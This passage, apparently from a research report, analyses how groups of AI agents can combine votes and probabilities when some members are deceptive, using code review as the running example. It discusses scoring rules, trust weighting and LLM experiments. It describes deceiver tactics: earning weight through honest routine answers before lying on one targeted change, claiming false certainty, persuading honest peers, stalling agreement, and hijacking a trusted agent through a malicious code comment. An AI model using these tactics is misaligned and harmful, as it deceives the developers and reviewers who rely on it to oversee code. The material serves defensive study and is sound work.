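Guo and Kong tested their rules on 100 image classifiers, each trained on 20,000 pictures drawn at random from the same set of 50,000. The classifiers predicted whether a picture belonged to a particular class, such as cats, and were right about 85% of the time. Guo and Kong then added different numbers of deceivers that always contradicted the majority of the honest classifiers.

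Under squared loss, their rule did best and the majority vote came close. Averaging the votes worked well with a few deceivers but got much worse as their number grew. For example, if 90 of 100 honest classifiers are right and 50 deceivers vote for the wrong answer, the average vote for the right answer is only 0.60, while the majority still chooses it by 90 votes to 60. When the group had to give a definite answer, the majority vote and the random version of the truncated mean were both right about 96% of the time, compared with 98% for a single classifier trained on all the pictures.

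Guo and Kong also tested their rule against deceivers that voted at random. When there were few deceivers, averaging did better because the rule was too conservative for such a weak attack.

The majority vote succeeded despite its poor guarantee because most of these classifiers were right about most pictures, which left the deceivers few close votes to reverse. The guarantee is poor because it has to hold for the worst pattern of errors. Language models that tend to make the same mistakes would give a deceiver more opportunities.

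### Why the theorem does not cover probabilities

These guarantees all apply to votes. Guo and Kong's results for probabilities are much worse, even with only one deceiver. Suppose one honest agent knows the truth and the others know nothing.

1. If the change is safe, the informed agent reports 1, the other honest agents report 0.5 and the deceiver reports 0.
2. If the change is unsafe, the informed agent reports 0, the other honest agents report 0.5 and the deceiver reports 1.

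The group sees the same list both times, with one 1, one 0 and the rest 0.5. If it can't tell which agent is which, no rule can guarantee a better result than always answering 0.5, which has a regret of 0.25 under squared loss. Adding honest agents doesn't help. With more than two possible outcomes, the number of deceivers needed for this is one less than the number of outcomes.

Part of this weakness exists even without deceivers. Chen, Peng and Tang (2026) note in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* that the largest regret is already 0.25 with two honest experts whose evidence may be correlated in any way. If the experts' evidence is independent given the truth, a formula based on their log-odds keeps the regret below 0.0226, but in Guo and Kong's analysis a single deceiver raises it to 0.25 even under that condition.

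The damage depends on how much the group relies on a few members. Guo and Kong measure this reliance by how much the ideal aggregator's answer could change if *k* honest reports were different, and show that regret can be large only if that change is large. If reviewers' knowledge overlaps, no single reviewer is essential, and a deceiver can do less damage by imitating an honest one. A group that depends on one security specialist is far more vulnerable.

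The truncated mean may still be a sensible way to combine probabilities, as in profiles A and B, but it has not been proven optimal there.

### Trimming and exaggeration

Dropping the extremes doesn't remove the incentive for sincere agents to exaggerate. Suppose five agents want results of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If they report these values, dropping the highest and lowest gives a truncated mean of 0.53. If the agent that wants 0.7 reports 1 instead, the group drops the 1 and keeps the 0.9, which raises the result to 0.60. Louis and colleagues prove that when members can coordinate their reports, nearly all of them still report one end of the scale or the other unless the group takes the median. In their experiment, most reports were at the extremes under both the mean and the truncated mean.

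Evidence from sports judging is more encouraging. Krumer and colleagues studied 29,383 scores in freeski halfpipe, where the panel began dropping the highest and lowest scores in the 2018/19 season. Before the change, judges gave athletes from their own country higher scores than the rest of the panel did, by 0.43 points out of 100 for men and 0.58 for women. Afterwards, they scored men from their own country 0.10 points lower than the rest of the panel did and women 0.21 points higher, and the favouritism was mostly no longer statistically significant.

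The arithmetic of trimming probably explains little of this. *Taste or Strategy?* (2026) estimates that with nine figure skating judges, about 97% of a typical judge's favouritism survives trimming, because the bias is small compared with ordinary disagreement among judges. Krumer and colleagues suggest that judges care about their reputations, and the official results publicly mark every discarded score. An AI agent with no reputation to protect would not have this reason to limit its bias.

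### The honest dissenter

Trimming removes the same number of reports whether or not anyone is lying. In the earlier example of a hidden flaw, four honest agents reported 0.80 and a fifth, which had found the flaw, reported 0.001. The truncated mean drops the 0.001 and one of the 0.80s and returns 0.80. The plain mean of 0.64 was also above the 0.5 threshold for approving the change, but it at least showed that something was wrong.

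A higher threshold doesn't restore the discarded warning. In the earlier case with four reports of 0.95 and a threshold of 0.9, the truncated mean and the median both approve the change, while the plain mean rejects it. Even two dissenters may not be enough to block a change under the truncated mean. With reports of 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.001 and 0.001, the plain mean is 0.48 and the truncated mean is 0.53, so at a threshold of 0.5 only the plain mean rejects the change.

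Discarding extreme reports loses little information when they are mostly noise. Jose and Winkler (2008), in *Simple robust averages of forecasts*, found trimmed means slightly more accurate than plain averages on the data they examined. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* adds that dropping the outer forecasts can correct an underconfident average. In code review, however, the agent furthest from the others may be the only one that found the flaw.

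A group can leave a report out of the average and still act on it. In freeski, a head judge oversees the panel, and since the 2019/20 season an automatic alert has flagged large gaps between scores. A code-review system could likewise send a change to a person or a further test when a discarded report is far below the rest. A deceptive agent could then trigger needless checks, but it could not block good changes by itself.

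Another option is to discard agents instead of reports. In *Combining imperfect knowledge of maybe corrupted sources*, Gavin and Bonnevay compare experts' answers across many yes-or-no questions, remove any expert that disagrees too often with too many of the others, and let the rest vote. In one calculation, 250 of 1,000 experts are corrupt, and each honest expert knows a tenth of the answers and makes no mistakes. The average error is below 2% whatever the corrupt experts do. A majority vote of all 1,000 experts would fail, because only about 75 honest experts answer each question and the 250 corrupt ones can outvote them.

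With suitable limits, this method lets an honest agent keep its vote after one unpopular objection. But a deceiver can also keep its vote by answering honestly about ordinary changes and lying only about the one that matters.

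## Weighting agents by their track record

A group that answers many questions can learn which agents to trust. If developers eventually find out whether each code change was safe, they can score every report and give the more accurate agents more weight. Defences that treat each question separately, such as trimming, can't use this information. But weighting by track record also lets a deceptive agent gain weight by answering honestly, then use that weight when it lies about the one change it is targeting.

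### Scores that reward honest reports

A scoring rule is proper if an agent that cares only about its expected score does best by reporting what it believes. The Brier score is proper. Suppose an agent believes that a change is safe with probability *b* and reports *r*. Its penalty is (1 − *r*)² if the change is safe and *r*² if it isn't, so it expects a penalty of

*b*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *b*)*r*² = (*r* − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*).

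The agent can't affect the last term, and the first is zero only when *r* = *b*. For example, an agent that believes 0.70 expects a penalty of 0.21 if it reports 0.70, 0.25 if it reports 0.50, and 0.30 if it reports 1.

The absolute difference between report and outcome is not a proper scoring rule, because an agent can gain by claiming certainty it doesn't have. The same agent, which believes the probability is 0.70, expects a penalty of 0.42 if it reports 0.70 but only 0.30 if it reports 1.

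The logarithmic score is also proper. Its penalty is −ln of the probability the agent gave to what happened, and it has no upper limit. If a deceiver believes an event has probability 0.05 but reports 0.999, its expected penalty rises from 0.20 to 6.56. Under the Brier score, the same lie raises the expected penalty from 0.05 to 0.95, and the penalty can't exceed 1.

### When the score is not what the agent wants

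In profile A, the deceiver's true estimate is 0.05, but it needs to report 0.90 to get the unsafe change approved under the mean. By the formula above, lying worsens its expected score by (0.90 − 0.05)², or about 0.72. The deceiver will lie if it values approval more than that loss in score.

A weaker interest also distorts reports. Suppose an agent in a group of *n* gains *v* times the group's mean probability, minus its own Brier penalty. If it believes the probability is *b*, its best report is *b* + *v*/(2*n*), as long as that is no more than 1. With five agents and *v* = 1, it reports 0.10 above its belief. The expected penalty for lying grows with the square of the gap between report and belief, so a small lie adds very little to it.

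Proper scores also stop encouraging honest reports if only the top scorer gets a reward. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes two forecasters who give an event probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports more than 0.9 instead, she wins if it does happen, which she thinks has an 80% chance. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results admitted that he had modelled his rivals' likely entries and searched for the entry most likely to win a prize. Developers who test several agents and keep only the best scorer are running the same kind of contest.

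Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a deterministic rule can always make honesty the single best strategy. Their solution is a lottery in which each of *n* forecasters wins with probability

1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (own score − average score of the others),

where the score is 1 minus the Brier penalty. A forecaster can't change the others' scores, so she maximises her chance of winning by maximising her own expected score.

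*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with an event whose true probability is 0.5. Alice, Bob and Charlie report 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1. If the highest score wins, Alice always loses despite being exactly right, because Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't. In the lottery, Alice has a 39% chance of winning and the other two have 31% each. If she reported 1 instead, her chance would fall to 30%.

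The lottery needs far more data to find a good forecaster than choosing the agent with the highest total score. It awards one point per event, and the agent with the most points wins. Suppose developers have five agents and want a 95% chance of picking one whose accuracy is within 0.1 of the best agent's. By Frongillo and colleagues' bounds, about 900 events are enough if every agent is honest and the highest total score wins, while the lottery may need about 11,500.

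### Updating the weights

The standard way to learn weights is a multiplicative update. Every agent starts with a weight of 1, and after each outcome the system multiplies each agent's weight by 1 − *η* × loss, where *η* sets the speed of learning. The group then takes a weighted vote or average.

Suppose the group approves the change in profile A and then discovers it was unsafe. The update below uses Brier losses and *η* = 0.5.

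| Report | Loss | New weight | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (two agents) | 0.16 | 0.92 | 22% each |
| 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 22% |
| 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 22% |
| 1 (deceiver) | 1 | 0.50 | 12% |

If the same five reports come in for the next change, the weighted mean is 0.47 instead of 0.52 and the group rejects the change, so a deceiver that lies right away succeeds only once.

Updates of this kind guarantee "no regret", meaning that over many decisions the group's average loss is at most slightly worse than that of its best member. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) proves a bound on this gap for one version, which with five agents works out at 0.08 per decision after 1,000 decisions and 0.025 after 10,000. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* gives a similar guarantee, relative to the best fixed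 set of weights, for pools that match a bounded scoring rule, such as linear pooling with the Brier score.

### Agents that want influence

Freeman and colleagues show that an agent that wants a large share of the weight can gain by misreporting, even with a proper score. Suppose *η* = 0.5, one of five agents believes the event has probability 0.5, and the other four report 0. If the event happens, the other four lose half their weight, so each unit of weight the first agent keeps is a larger share of the total. Scoring well therefore matters more to it in that case, and its best report is about 0.58 instead of 0.5.

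The gain is tiny, from an expected share of 24.19% to 24.26%. Freeman and colleagues remove it by multiplying each agent's share by 1 − *η* × (own loss − weighted average loss). The shares then sum to 1 without rescaling. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) gives the general reason this works: if an agent's next share falls linearly as its loss rises, the report that minimises its expected loss also maximises its expected share.

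When Freeman and colleagues tested this version on forecasts of 267 American football games, it was about as accurate as the ordinary multiplicative update. A third method, which has no guarantee of honesty, beat both.

Their rule assumes that agents look only one round ahead. An agent that also cares about its share in later rounds can sometimes gain by misreporting, though only slightly in their examples. Frongillo and colleagues prove that some standard learning rules keep such agents' reports close to their beliefs and still have no regret. *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) gives the first no-regret method under which these agents always do best by being completely honest, but its regret bound is larger, growing with the square root of the number of agents instead of the square root of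 that number's logarithm.

In all of this work, agents want to be influential or to be chosen. A deceiver also wants influence, but so that it can mislead the group on a question it cares about. Until that question arrives, it has the same incentives as the agents in these models, so a rule that rewards honesty also helps the deceiver build up weight.

### The patient deceiver

Suppose each wrong vote halves an agent's weight. After a run of routine changes, the four honest agents have made three mistakes each, and the deceiver, which is more capable, has made none. The honest agents now have a weight of 0.125 each, or 0.5 together, while the deceiver still has a weight of 1, which is two thirds of the total. The deceiver can then approve the change it cares about even if all four honest agents vote to reject it. If honest agents misjudge 30% of changes, they will average three mistakes each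 after only about ten changes.

The deceiver received this weight because it really was the most accurate agent. The same would happen with the log-odds weights described earlier, which also let one very accurate agent outweigh four weaker ones. It is a mistake to assume that accuracy on routine changes predicts honesty on an important one.

After the lie, the deceiver's weight falls to 0.5, equal to the honest agents' combined weight. Once each honest agent has made another mistake, the deceiver again holds two thirds of the total weight. A deceiver can make as many errors as an honest agent without losing weight relative to it, and it can choose when to make them.

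A deceiver that is no more accurate than the others can't take over this way. But an attacker may not need a capable deceiver of its own. If a malicious comment in the code hijacks the agent with the best record, the attacker immediately gets that agent's weight. New agents are also a risk if the system gives each one a weight of 1, because a deceiver that joins after the honest agents have made three mistakes each immediately holds two thirds of the total weight.

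*Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction* (Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang, 2020) studies a group with one honest expert, which is right with a fixed probability, and one malicious expert, which knows every answer. *Toward Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System* (2020) uses the same setup to compare malicious experts that plan all their lies in advance with those that react to events. An expert that plans in advance does no better in the long run than one that lies every time and soon loses all its weight, but an expert that reacts does better.

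In one strategy that Bayraktar and colleagues analyse, the malicious expert lies when it has half the weight. If it loses weight as a result, it tells the truth until a mistake by the honest expert makes the weights equal again. If the honest expert is right 70% of the time and errors halve an expert's weight, the group's average loss is 0.335, compared with 0.30 for the honest expert alone. No strategy can raise the loss above 0.51. If the weight updates shrink over time, the long-run average loss returns to 0.30 whatever the malicious expert does.

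That result is reassuring only if every decision matters equally. In a thousand decisions, one disastrous approval adds 0.001 to the average loss.

### Caps, slower updates and important questions

Developers can change how the weights are updated so that a deceptive agent gains less by waiting to deceive. The table shows the deceiver's share of the total weight after each honest agent has made three mistakes on routine changes and the deceiver has made none.

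| Rule | Deceiver's share |
|---|---|
| Each error halves the weight | 67% |
| The same, but no agent's share may exceed 30% | 30% |
| Each error cuts the weight by 10% | 26% |
| An error cuts the weight by 5% on a routine change and by half on an important one | 23% |
| Equal weights | 20% |

Of the three changes, only a cap limits the deceiver permanently. With a cap of 30%, the other four agents have 17.5% each, so the deceiver needs two of them on its side, as it would with equal votes. But the cap also limits an honest expert. In the earlier group with one agent that is right 90% of the time and four that are right 60% of the time, the capped vote works like a plain majority and is right 79% of the time instead of 90%.

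Slower updates delay the problem but make it worse. If each error cuts an agent's weight by 10%, the deceiver outweighs the honest agents only after they have made 14 mistakes each, rather than three under halving. After 20 mistakes each, it again has about two thirds of the weight. It can then win seven votes in a row with lies if the honest agents make no more mistakes, whereas under halving a single lie ends its majority. Letting trust build slowly and fall quickly would be safer, although honest agents would then also lose a lot of weight for an ordinary mistake.

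If the system scores agents by the importance of each decision, an agent has to be right about important decisions to gain influence over them. But there may be few such decisions, so the weights stay close to equal for a long time. A lie still counts at the agent's full weight, because the system can lower that weight only afterwards. The developers must also decide which decisions are important before the deceiver chooses where to lie, and they might rate a change to a help page as minor when it contains the one line an attacker needs.

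### Credibility scores for language models

Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, applied this idea to groups of language models. Each agent starts with a credibility score of, for example, 0.5. After every question:

1. A coordinating model combines the agents' answers, taking their credibility scores into account.
2. A separate judge, GPT-4o mini, gives the group's answer a reward between −1 and 1.
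3. The judge reads the discussion and estimates how much each agent contributed to the answer.
4. The system multiplies each agent's credibility by 1 + *η* × contribution × reward.

If *η* is 0.5, an agent with a contribution of 0.4 gains 20% after a perfect answer and loses 20% after a completely wrong one. An honest agent that the group ignored loses little when the group is wrong.

In the main experiments, three of the five agents were instructed to insert subtle errors. Adding credibility scores to the coordinator raised accuracy on school mathematics from 65% to 75.5% with Qwen2.5 agents, and from 23% to 43% with Llama 3.2 agents that passed messages along a chain. Most gains across the four benchmarks were between 5 and 26 percentage points, but in one case accuracy fell by 7 points.

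Plain majority voting still did better on school mathematics, even though most of the agents were adversarial. Some of them switched to the right answer during the discussion. The scores also depended on the quality of the judge. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced the judge with a small Llama model, accuracy in their best mathematics set-up fell by 54%. They acknowledge that if a group needs a stronger model as its judge, it might be better to ask that model the question directly.

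These adversaries attacked from the start, so their scores fell quickly. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests an "on-off attack", in which malicious agents first build a reputation and then attack on every later task. The MiniRep system combines each agent's record with checks on its current answer. A small language model estimates whether the answer is correct, and another program looks for signs of manipulation. The system also limits the total weight of agents that run on the same model, so that several copies don't count as independent support.

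Zhang and colleagues tested ten agents, three of them malicious. In eight tests on programming tasks with patient attackers, MiniRep beat the best of seven other methods five times, tied twice and lost once. It won by 1 to 3 percentage points over methods that already scored about 80%.

MiniRep's results on competition mathematics look stronger. Averaged over all types of attack, it scored 62%, against 54% for the best alternative. But it led by almost the same margin without any attack, 67% to 59%. Most of its advantage therefore seems to come from filtering out weak answers, which helps whether or not any agent is deceptive.

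### Excluding suspected members

Some systems remove a suspected agent from the vote altogether. *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proposes one called STAR. A language model checks every sentence an agent writes and gives a confidence for each verdict. STAR adds up the confidence values of the sentences it considers false and excludes the agent from the final majority vote if the total passes a threshold. It also attaches corrections to the agent's messages before the other agents read them.

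The table shows the share of questions that groups of GPT-5-Nano agents answered correctly. In the cooperative attack, the malicious agents adjusted their arguments to support one another. G-Safeguard is an earlier method that uses a neural network to find and isolate suspicious agents.

| Questions and attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, independent | 54% | 74% | 78% |
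| General knowledge, cooperative | 39% | 70% | 80% |
| Logic, independent | 19% | 47% | 45% |
| Logic, cooperative | 7% | 52% | 41% |

Both methods help a great deal, but the figures don't show how much of STAR's gain comes from excluding agents and how much from correcting their messages.

STAR scores agents on what they say now, so an agent can't use a good record to protect itself when it starts lying. But the verifier may still miss the decisive lie if it can't recognise it. Because STAR adds up suspicion across sentences, it also penalises long answers. Three sentences that the verifier rates false with confidence 0.4 each add up to 1.2, more than one obvious lie at 0.95, so an honest agent that explains an unusual flaw at length could lose its vote. Excluding one honest agent from a group of five raises the deceiver's share of the vote from 20% to 25%.

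### When nobody checks the answers

Weighting agents by their track record requires somebody to find out whether their past judgments were right. In code review, somebody may discover a flaw in an approved change months later, but if the group rejects a change, nobody may ever learn whether it was safe. A deceptive agent that blocks good changes could therefore keep a record with no known errors. Developers can reduce this problem by testing a random sample of rejected changes.

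They can also plant questions to which they already know the answers. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence in which the system's owner does this periodically and uses the results to set how much each agent influences the others. To catch an agent that is waiting for a particular kind of question before it lies, the planted questions must look like that kind. For example, an agent might plan to lie about the first change to the login code. If one in five such changes is planted, the agent has a 20% chance of exposing itself before it does any harm. But it will pass every test if the planted changes are all routine, because it has no reason to lie about those.

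A group can still compare its members with one another when no correct answers are known. MiniRep's checks rely partly on agreement between answers, and the correlation method described earlier estimates accuracy from agreement alone. Both can mistake an honest agent that often sees what others miss for an unreliable one, and a deceiver can earn a good record by siding with the majority on routine changes. Economists have designed payment schemes, known as peer prediction, that score each report against the other reports. Under these schemes, honesty can be a stable strategy for agents that care only about the payment, but so can giving the same answer every time. The payment may also fail to deter a deceiver, which cares about the decision. If developers can't check any answers, equal weights are safer, because a deceiver can't gain extra influence by building a good record first.

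## Experiments with deceptive agents in groups of language models

In many groups of language models, one model reads what the others wrote and then writes the group's answer, instead of combining their answers with a formula. A deceptive agent in such a group can submit a false report and also argue for it.

### When one model writes the answer

Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, tested a Mixture of Agents, a system that arranges models in layers. Three models answer a question, three more read those answers and write their own, and a seventh, the aggregator, reads the second set and writes the final answer.

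The first test used 805 general questions. A judge model compared each answer with GPT-4's, and the score was the share of comparisons won, adjusted for answer length. Llama 3.1 70B won 38.1% alone and 49.2% as the aggregator of an honest group. Wolf and colleagues then told one model in the second layer to argue for the opposite conclusion and allowed it to invent evidence. The win rate fell to 37.9%, so one deceiver among seven models removed the whole benefit of the group.

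That deceiver was Llama 3.1 405B, a larger model than the aggregator. Two smaller models in the same position lowered the group's score by 7.0 and 4.5 percentage points when they turned deceptive, compared with 11.3 for the large one. Using a larger aggregator improved the answers but didn't reduce the damage.

The second test used 500 hard multiple-choice questions about long passages. The aggregator couldn't see the passages, so it had to rely on the other agents. The honest agents knew the right answer and argued for it, while the deceiver argued for a wrong answer and against the right one.

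| Aggregator | Who had the passage | No deceiver | One deceiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Each agent had all of it | 98.2% | 71.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Each agent had all of it | 97.4% | 87.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Each agent had all of it | 99.0% | 91.8% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | Each agent had a different part | 92.8% | 44.3% |

The last row is the worst case that Wolf and colleagues found. It differs from the others in both its aggregator and how the agents shared the passage, so the divided passage may not explain the whole loss. In this set-up, a false answer did more harm than a missing one. When Wolf and colleagues removed the deceiver along with its part of the passage, accuracy rose by 15 to 45 points, depending on the aggregator and the type of deceiver.

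In the worst case, the best defence raised accuracy from 44% to 82%. With this defence, the system converts each second-layer answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then sorts the answers into two clusters and discards the smaller one. With three answers, it always discards one, even if all three are honest. If each agent has a different part of the passage, the discarded answer may be the only one based on the relevant part.

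In another defence, the aggregator answers seven times, once for each possible selection from the three answers, and a majority vote decides the final answer. This raised accuracy only to 61%. One likely reason is that four of the seven selections include the deceiver's answer.

### One agent that listens to five others

In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) studied a representative agent that heard from five peers and then decided alone. Each peer gave an answer and a one-sentence reason without seeing the others' answers. The experimenters told between zero and five of the peers to defend the same wrong answer. The table shows how often the representative was right when all six agents used GPT-4o.

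| Questions | 0 adversaries | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias, where the text leaves the answer open | 97% | 98% | 96% | 83% | 38% | 17% |
| Gender bias, where the text gives the answer | 93% | 93% | 91% | 66% | 50% | 39% |
| Science, engineering and mathematics | 54% | 51% | 48% | 41% | 29% | 20% |

In these tests, one adversary lowered the representative's accuracy by at most three points, and accuracy fell most steeply once the adversaries were a majority. The same happened with o4-mini, a model that reasons at length before it answers. On questions about race where the text left the answer open, its accuracy fell from 99% with two adversaries to 67% with three.

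It took fewer adversaries to mislead some weaker models. When Qwen2.5 14B had to decide whether a request needed an external tool, it was right 57% of the time with honest peers, 56% with one adversary and 41% with two.

Ko and colleagues didn't test voting, but their design partly determines how a vote would have turned out. With three adversaries among the five peers, a vote would always be wrong, because all three defend the same wrong answer. GPT-4o, as the judge, still got 83% of the first set of questions right, so a judge can resist a dishonest majority that would win a vote. With one or two adversaries, a vote would be right whenever the honest peers agreed on the right answer.

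One deceiver did much more damage in the reading test than in Ko and colleagues' experiment. In the reading test, the deceiver wrote one of the three answers the aggregator read, and the aggregator couldn't check them against the passage. Ko and colleagues' representative had four honest peers for each deceiver and could read the question and its context. A code-review system could likewise let its final judge check the reviews by showing it the code.

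### Arguments that change honest reports

A deceiver's own report affects the group through the aggregation rule, and all the bounds so far apply to that report. But the deceiver's arguments may also persuade honest agents to change their reports before the rule combines them. The rule can't undo this because it treats the changed reports like any other honest reports.

In profile A, all four honest agents lean against the unsafe change, so the deceiver loses a vote by four to one. If it persuades two of them, it wins by three to two. In profile B, the deceiver's report of 1 raises the mean only to 0.45. If its arguments also raise each honest report by 0.07, the mean reaches 0.51 and the group approves the change. One member's report can move the mean of five by at most 0.20, but a member can move it further by persuading the others to change their reports.

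This effect was strong in Wolf and colleagues' reading test. In one version, three deceivers filled the second layer, so the aggregator read only deceptive answers, and the group was right 64% of the time. In another, the deceivers filled the first layer and the aggregator read only honest agents' answers. Accuracy fell to 23%, half of what the aggregator, Llama 3.1 70B, scored alone (46%). The honest agents knew the right answer, but they had read the deceivers' arguments before writing their own.

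Honest agents' arguments can also influence deceivers. Deceivers in the second layer were less effective partly because they had read honest answers first. When Wolf and colleagues withheld those answers from them, deceivers closer to the aggregator did more harm.

Ko and colleagues varied the arguments while keeping the number of adversaries the same. They found three effects:

- **Ability.** On the question of whether a request needed a tool, a representative using Qwen2.5 7B was right 46% of the time against three adversaries using the same model. Against three that used the larger Qwen2.5 14B, it was right only 28% of the time.
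- **Length.** A single adversary did more harm when it wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence. For Qwen2.5 14B, the longer argument lowered accuracy by about 10 points on bias questions where the text gave the answer, but had little effect where the text left it open.
- **Style.** Three adversaries that claimed expertise, presented their case as logical or appealed to emotion lowered Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy by up to 7 further points on the open questions. The smaller Qwen2.5 7B was no easier to mislead in this way.

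A vote would have counted the long argument and the short one equally, so length can affect a vote only if the voters read one another's arguments first.

Other agents' votes may also sway a judge without any arguments. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests, a judge saw only the other agents' ranked ballots before answering a question from MMLU, the test of general knowledge. GPT-3.5 was right 65% of the time with genuine ballots and 37% with random ones, far below the 61% achieved by following one genuine ballot picked at random. GPT-4 fell from 82% to 71%. Even with genuine ballots, counting first choices was slightly more accurate than asking the judge.

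### Votes with unreliable voters

Zhao and colleagues also tested the effect of unreliable voters by gradually replacing ten agents using GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 with voters that answered at random. The system with a single judge failed first, while most voting rules kept their accuracy until four of the ten voters were unreliable. Plurality voting, which counts only first choices, did well compared with rules that use the whole ranking.

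Random voters are much less dangerous than deceivers. On a question with four options, four random voters give each option one vote on average, so they don't change the right answer's expected lead. Four deceivers can all vote for the same wrong answer. If six honest voters favour the right answer by four to two, the deceivers can make it lose by six to four. A single deceiver among ten voters can change the result only if the right answer is otherwise tied with a wrong one or one vote ahead of it.

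### Confidence and network layouts

Experiments on fault tolerance often limit which agents can communicate. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems*, connected seven agents in six layouts, including a chain, a star and a complete network in which every agent communicates with every other. Each agent adopts a connected agent's answer if that agent is more confident. The group then chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence. An answer from one agent with confidence 0.80 therefore beats an answer shared by two agents with confidences of 0.60 and 0.40, which average 0.50.

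In the main tests, six of the seven agents were faulty, and the group answered ten questions on each task. Zheng and colleagues measured confidence in two ways. When a program trained on the models' internal activity estimated the agents' confidence, the group got all ten questions right on each task in every layout. When the agents stated their own confidence, the group got nine or ten school mathematics questions right but only two to four safety questions.

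The layout determined how far the right answer spread. With the trained program, all seven agents ended up with the right answer in the complete network, three did in the chain, and two in a star with a faulty agent at its centre. The answer seems to have reached only the agents directly connected to the honest one.

The success against six faulty agents is limited evidence that the rule can withstand deception, because those agents appear to have been weaker models that made mistakes. A mistaken agent may truthfully report low confidence, but a deceptive agent can claim certainty. Under this rule, an answer supported by one agent with confidence 1 beats an answer supported by any number of honest agents whose average confidence is lower.

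Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested the rule against exactly this lie. Most of their groups had four strong honest agents, two weaker honest ones and one adversary that gave a weak model's answer with a stated confidence of 1. They compared the rule with their own method, Self-Anchored Consensus, which ignores stated confidence:

1. Each agent answers the question and rates its own answer from 0 to 1.
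2. It rates every answer it receives in the same way.
3. It looks at the answers it rated below its own and discards the lowest-rated ones, up to a maximum of three.
4. It reads the remaining answers and revises its own.

The agents repeated the last three steps for six rounds. The table shows the strong agents' accuracy before and after the exchange in a complete network. In the last row, the group had four honest agents, all using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and three adversaries.

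| Mathematics test | Stated confidence | Agents' own ratings |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 68% to 47% | 68% to 72% |
| AIME 2025 | 78% to 0% | 74% to 67% |
| HMMT-25 | 100% to 10% | 100% to 93% |

Under the confidence rule, one false claim of certainty left every honest agent with a wrong answer on every AIME problem. Self-Anchored Consensus prevented most of the damage, and on MATH-500 it also raised the weaker agents' accuracy from 42% to 55%.

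The method resembles trimming, except that it removes answers only from the bottom of each agent's ratings. Lee and colleagues prove a similar guarantee. If the network has enough connections and no agent has more than three unreliable neighbours, each agent rates every answer it keeps at least as highly as some reliable agent's answer. But a highly rated answer can still be wrong, because an agent can discard only the lies it recognises. The adversaries in these experiments repeated a weak model's answers instead of designing persuasive ones. With seven agents, the method also takes 91 model calls over six rounds, compared with seven for a vote without discussion.

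### Agreement on a number

Agents can also settle on a number by talking until they agree. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each honest agent a random number from 0 to 50 and let the group exchange proposals for up to 50 rounds. A run ended early if two thirds of the agents voted to stop. It succeeded if all the honest agents then held the same number and one of them had started with it. No number was better than any other, so the test measured agreement and not accuracy.

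Even without faulty agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The larger of two Qwen3 models succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller in 15.8%. Groups of four did better than groups of sixteen. Telling the larger model that malicious agents might be present lowered its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though there were none.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four faulty agents to a group of eight honest ones and told the faulty agents to prevent agreement. Fewer runs succeeded. Most failed runs ran out of time, and the honest agents seldom settled on a number that none of them had started with. Any member that can keep a discussion going has something close to a veto. Taking the mean or median of the agents' numbers removes that power, because it gives a result however much the numbers differ. The experiment doesn't show how well a deceiver could steer the group towards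 a particular number, since the faulty agents weren't trying to do that.

### Choosing the answer most like the others

Written answers have no mean or median, but a group can choose the one most similar to the rest. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) proposes such a rule, called SecMAS. It measures the similarity between every pair of answers by comparing their embeddings. If a group has *m* agents and at most *f* are malicious, an answer's score is the sum of its similarities to the *m* − *f* − 2 answers most like it. The group adopts the answer with the highest score.

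With ten agents, two of them malicious, each answer's score depends on six other answers. When a malicious answer is scored, at most one of those six can come from the other malicious agent, so at least five come from honest agents. A malicious answer therefore has to resemble what honest agents wrote to win.

Wang and colleagues tested the rule on 500 tasks in education, finance, healthcare, law and news. A manager model divided each task among groups of ten agents, and one group contained two malicious agents. They compared SecMAS with five alternatives, including a summary written by the manager, the answer with the highest stated confidence, and the answer with the best score from several evaluator models. Attacks succeeded in up to 100% of tasks against the alternatives but almost never against SecMAS, even when the attackers knew the rule and had seen the honest answers. When the manager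 wrote a summary, even attackers that knew neither the method nor the other answers made the final answer wrong in 61% of news tasks.

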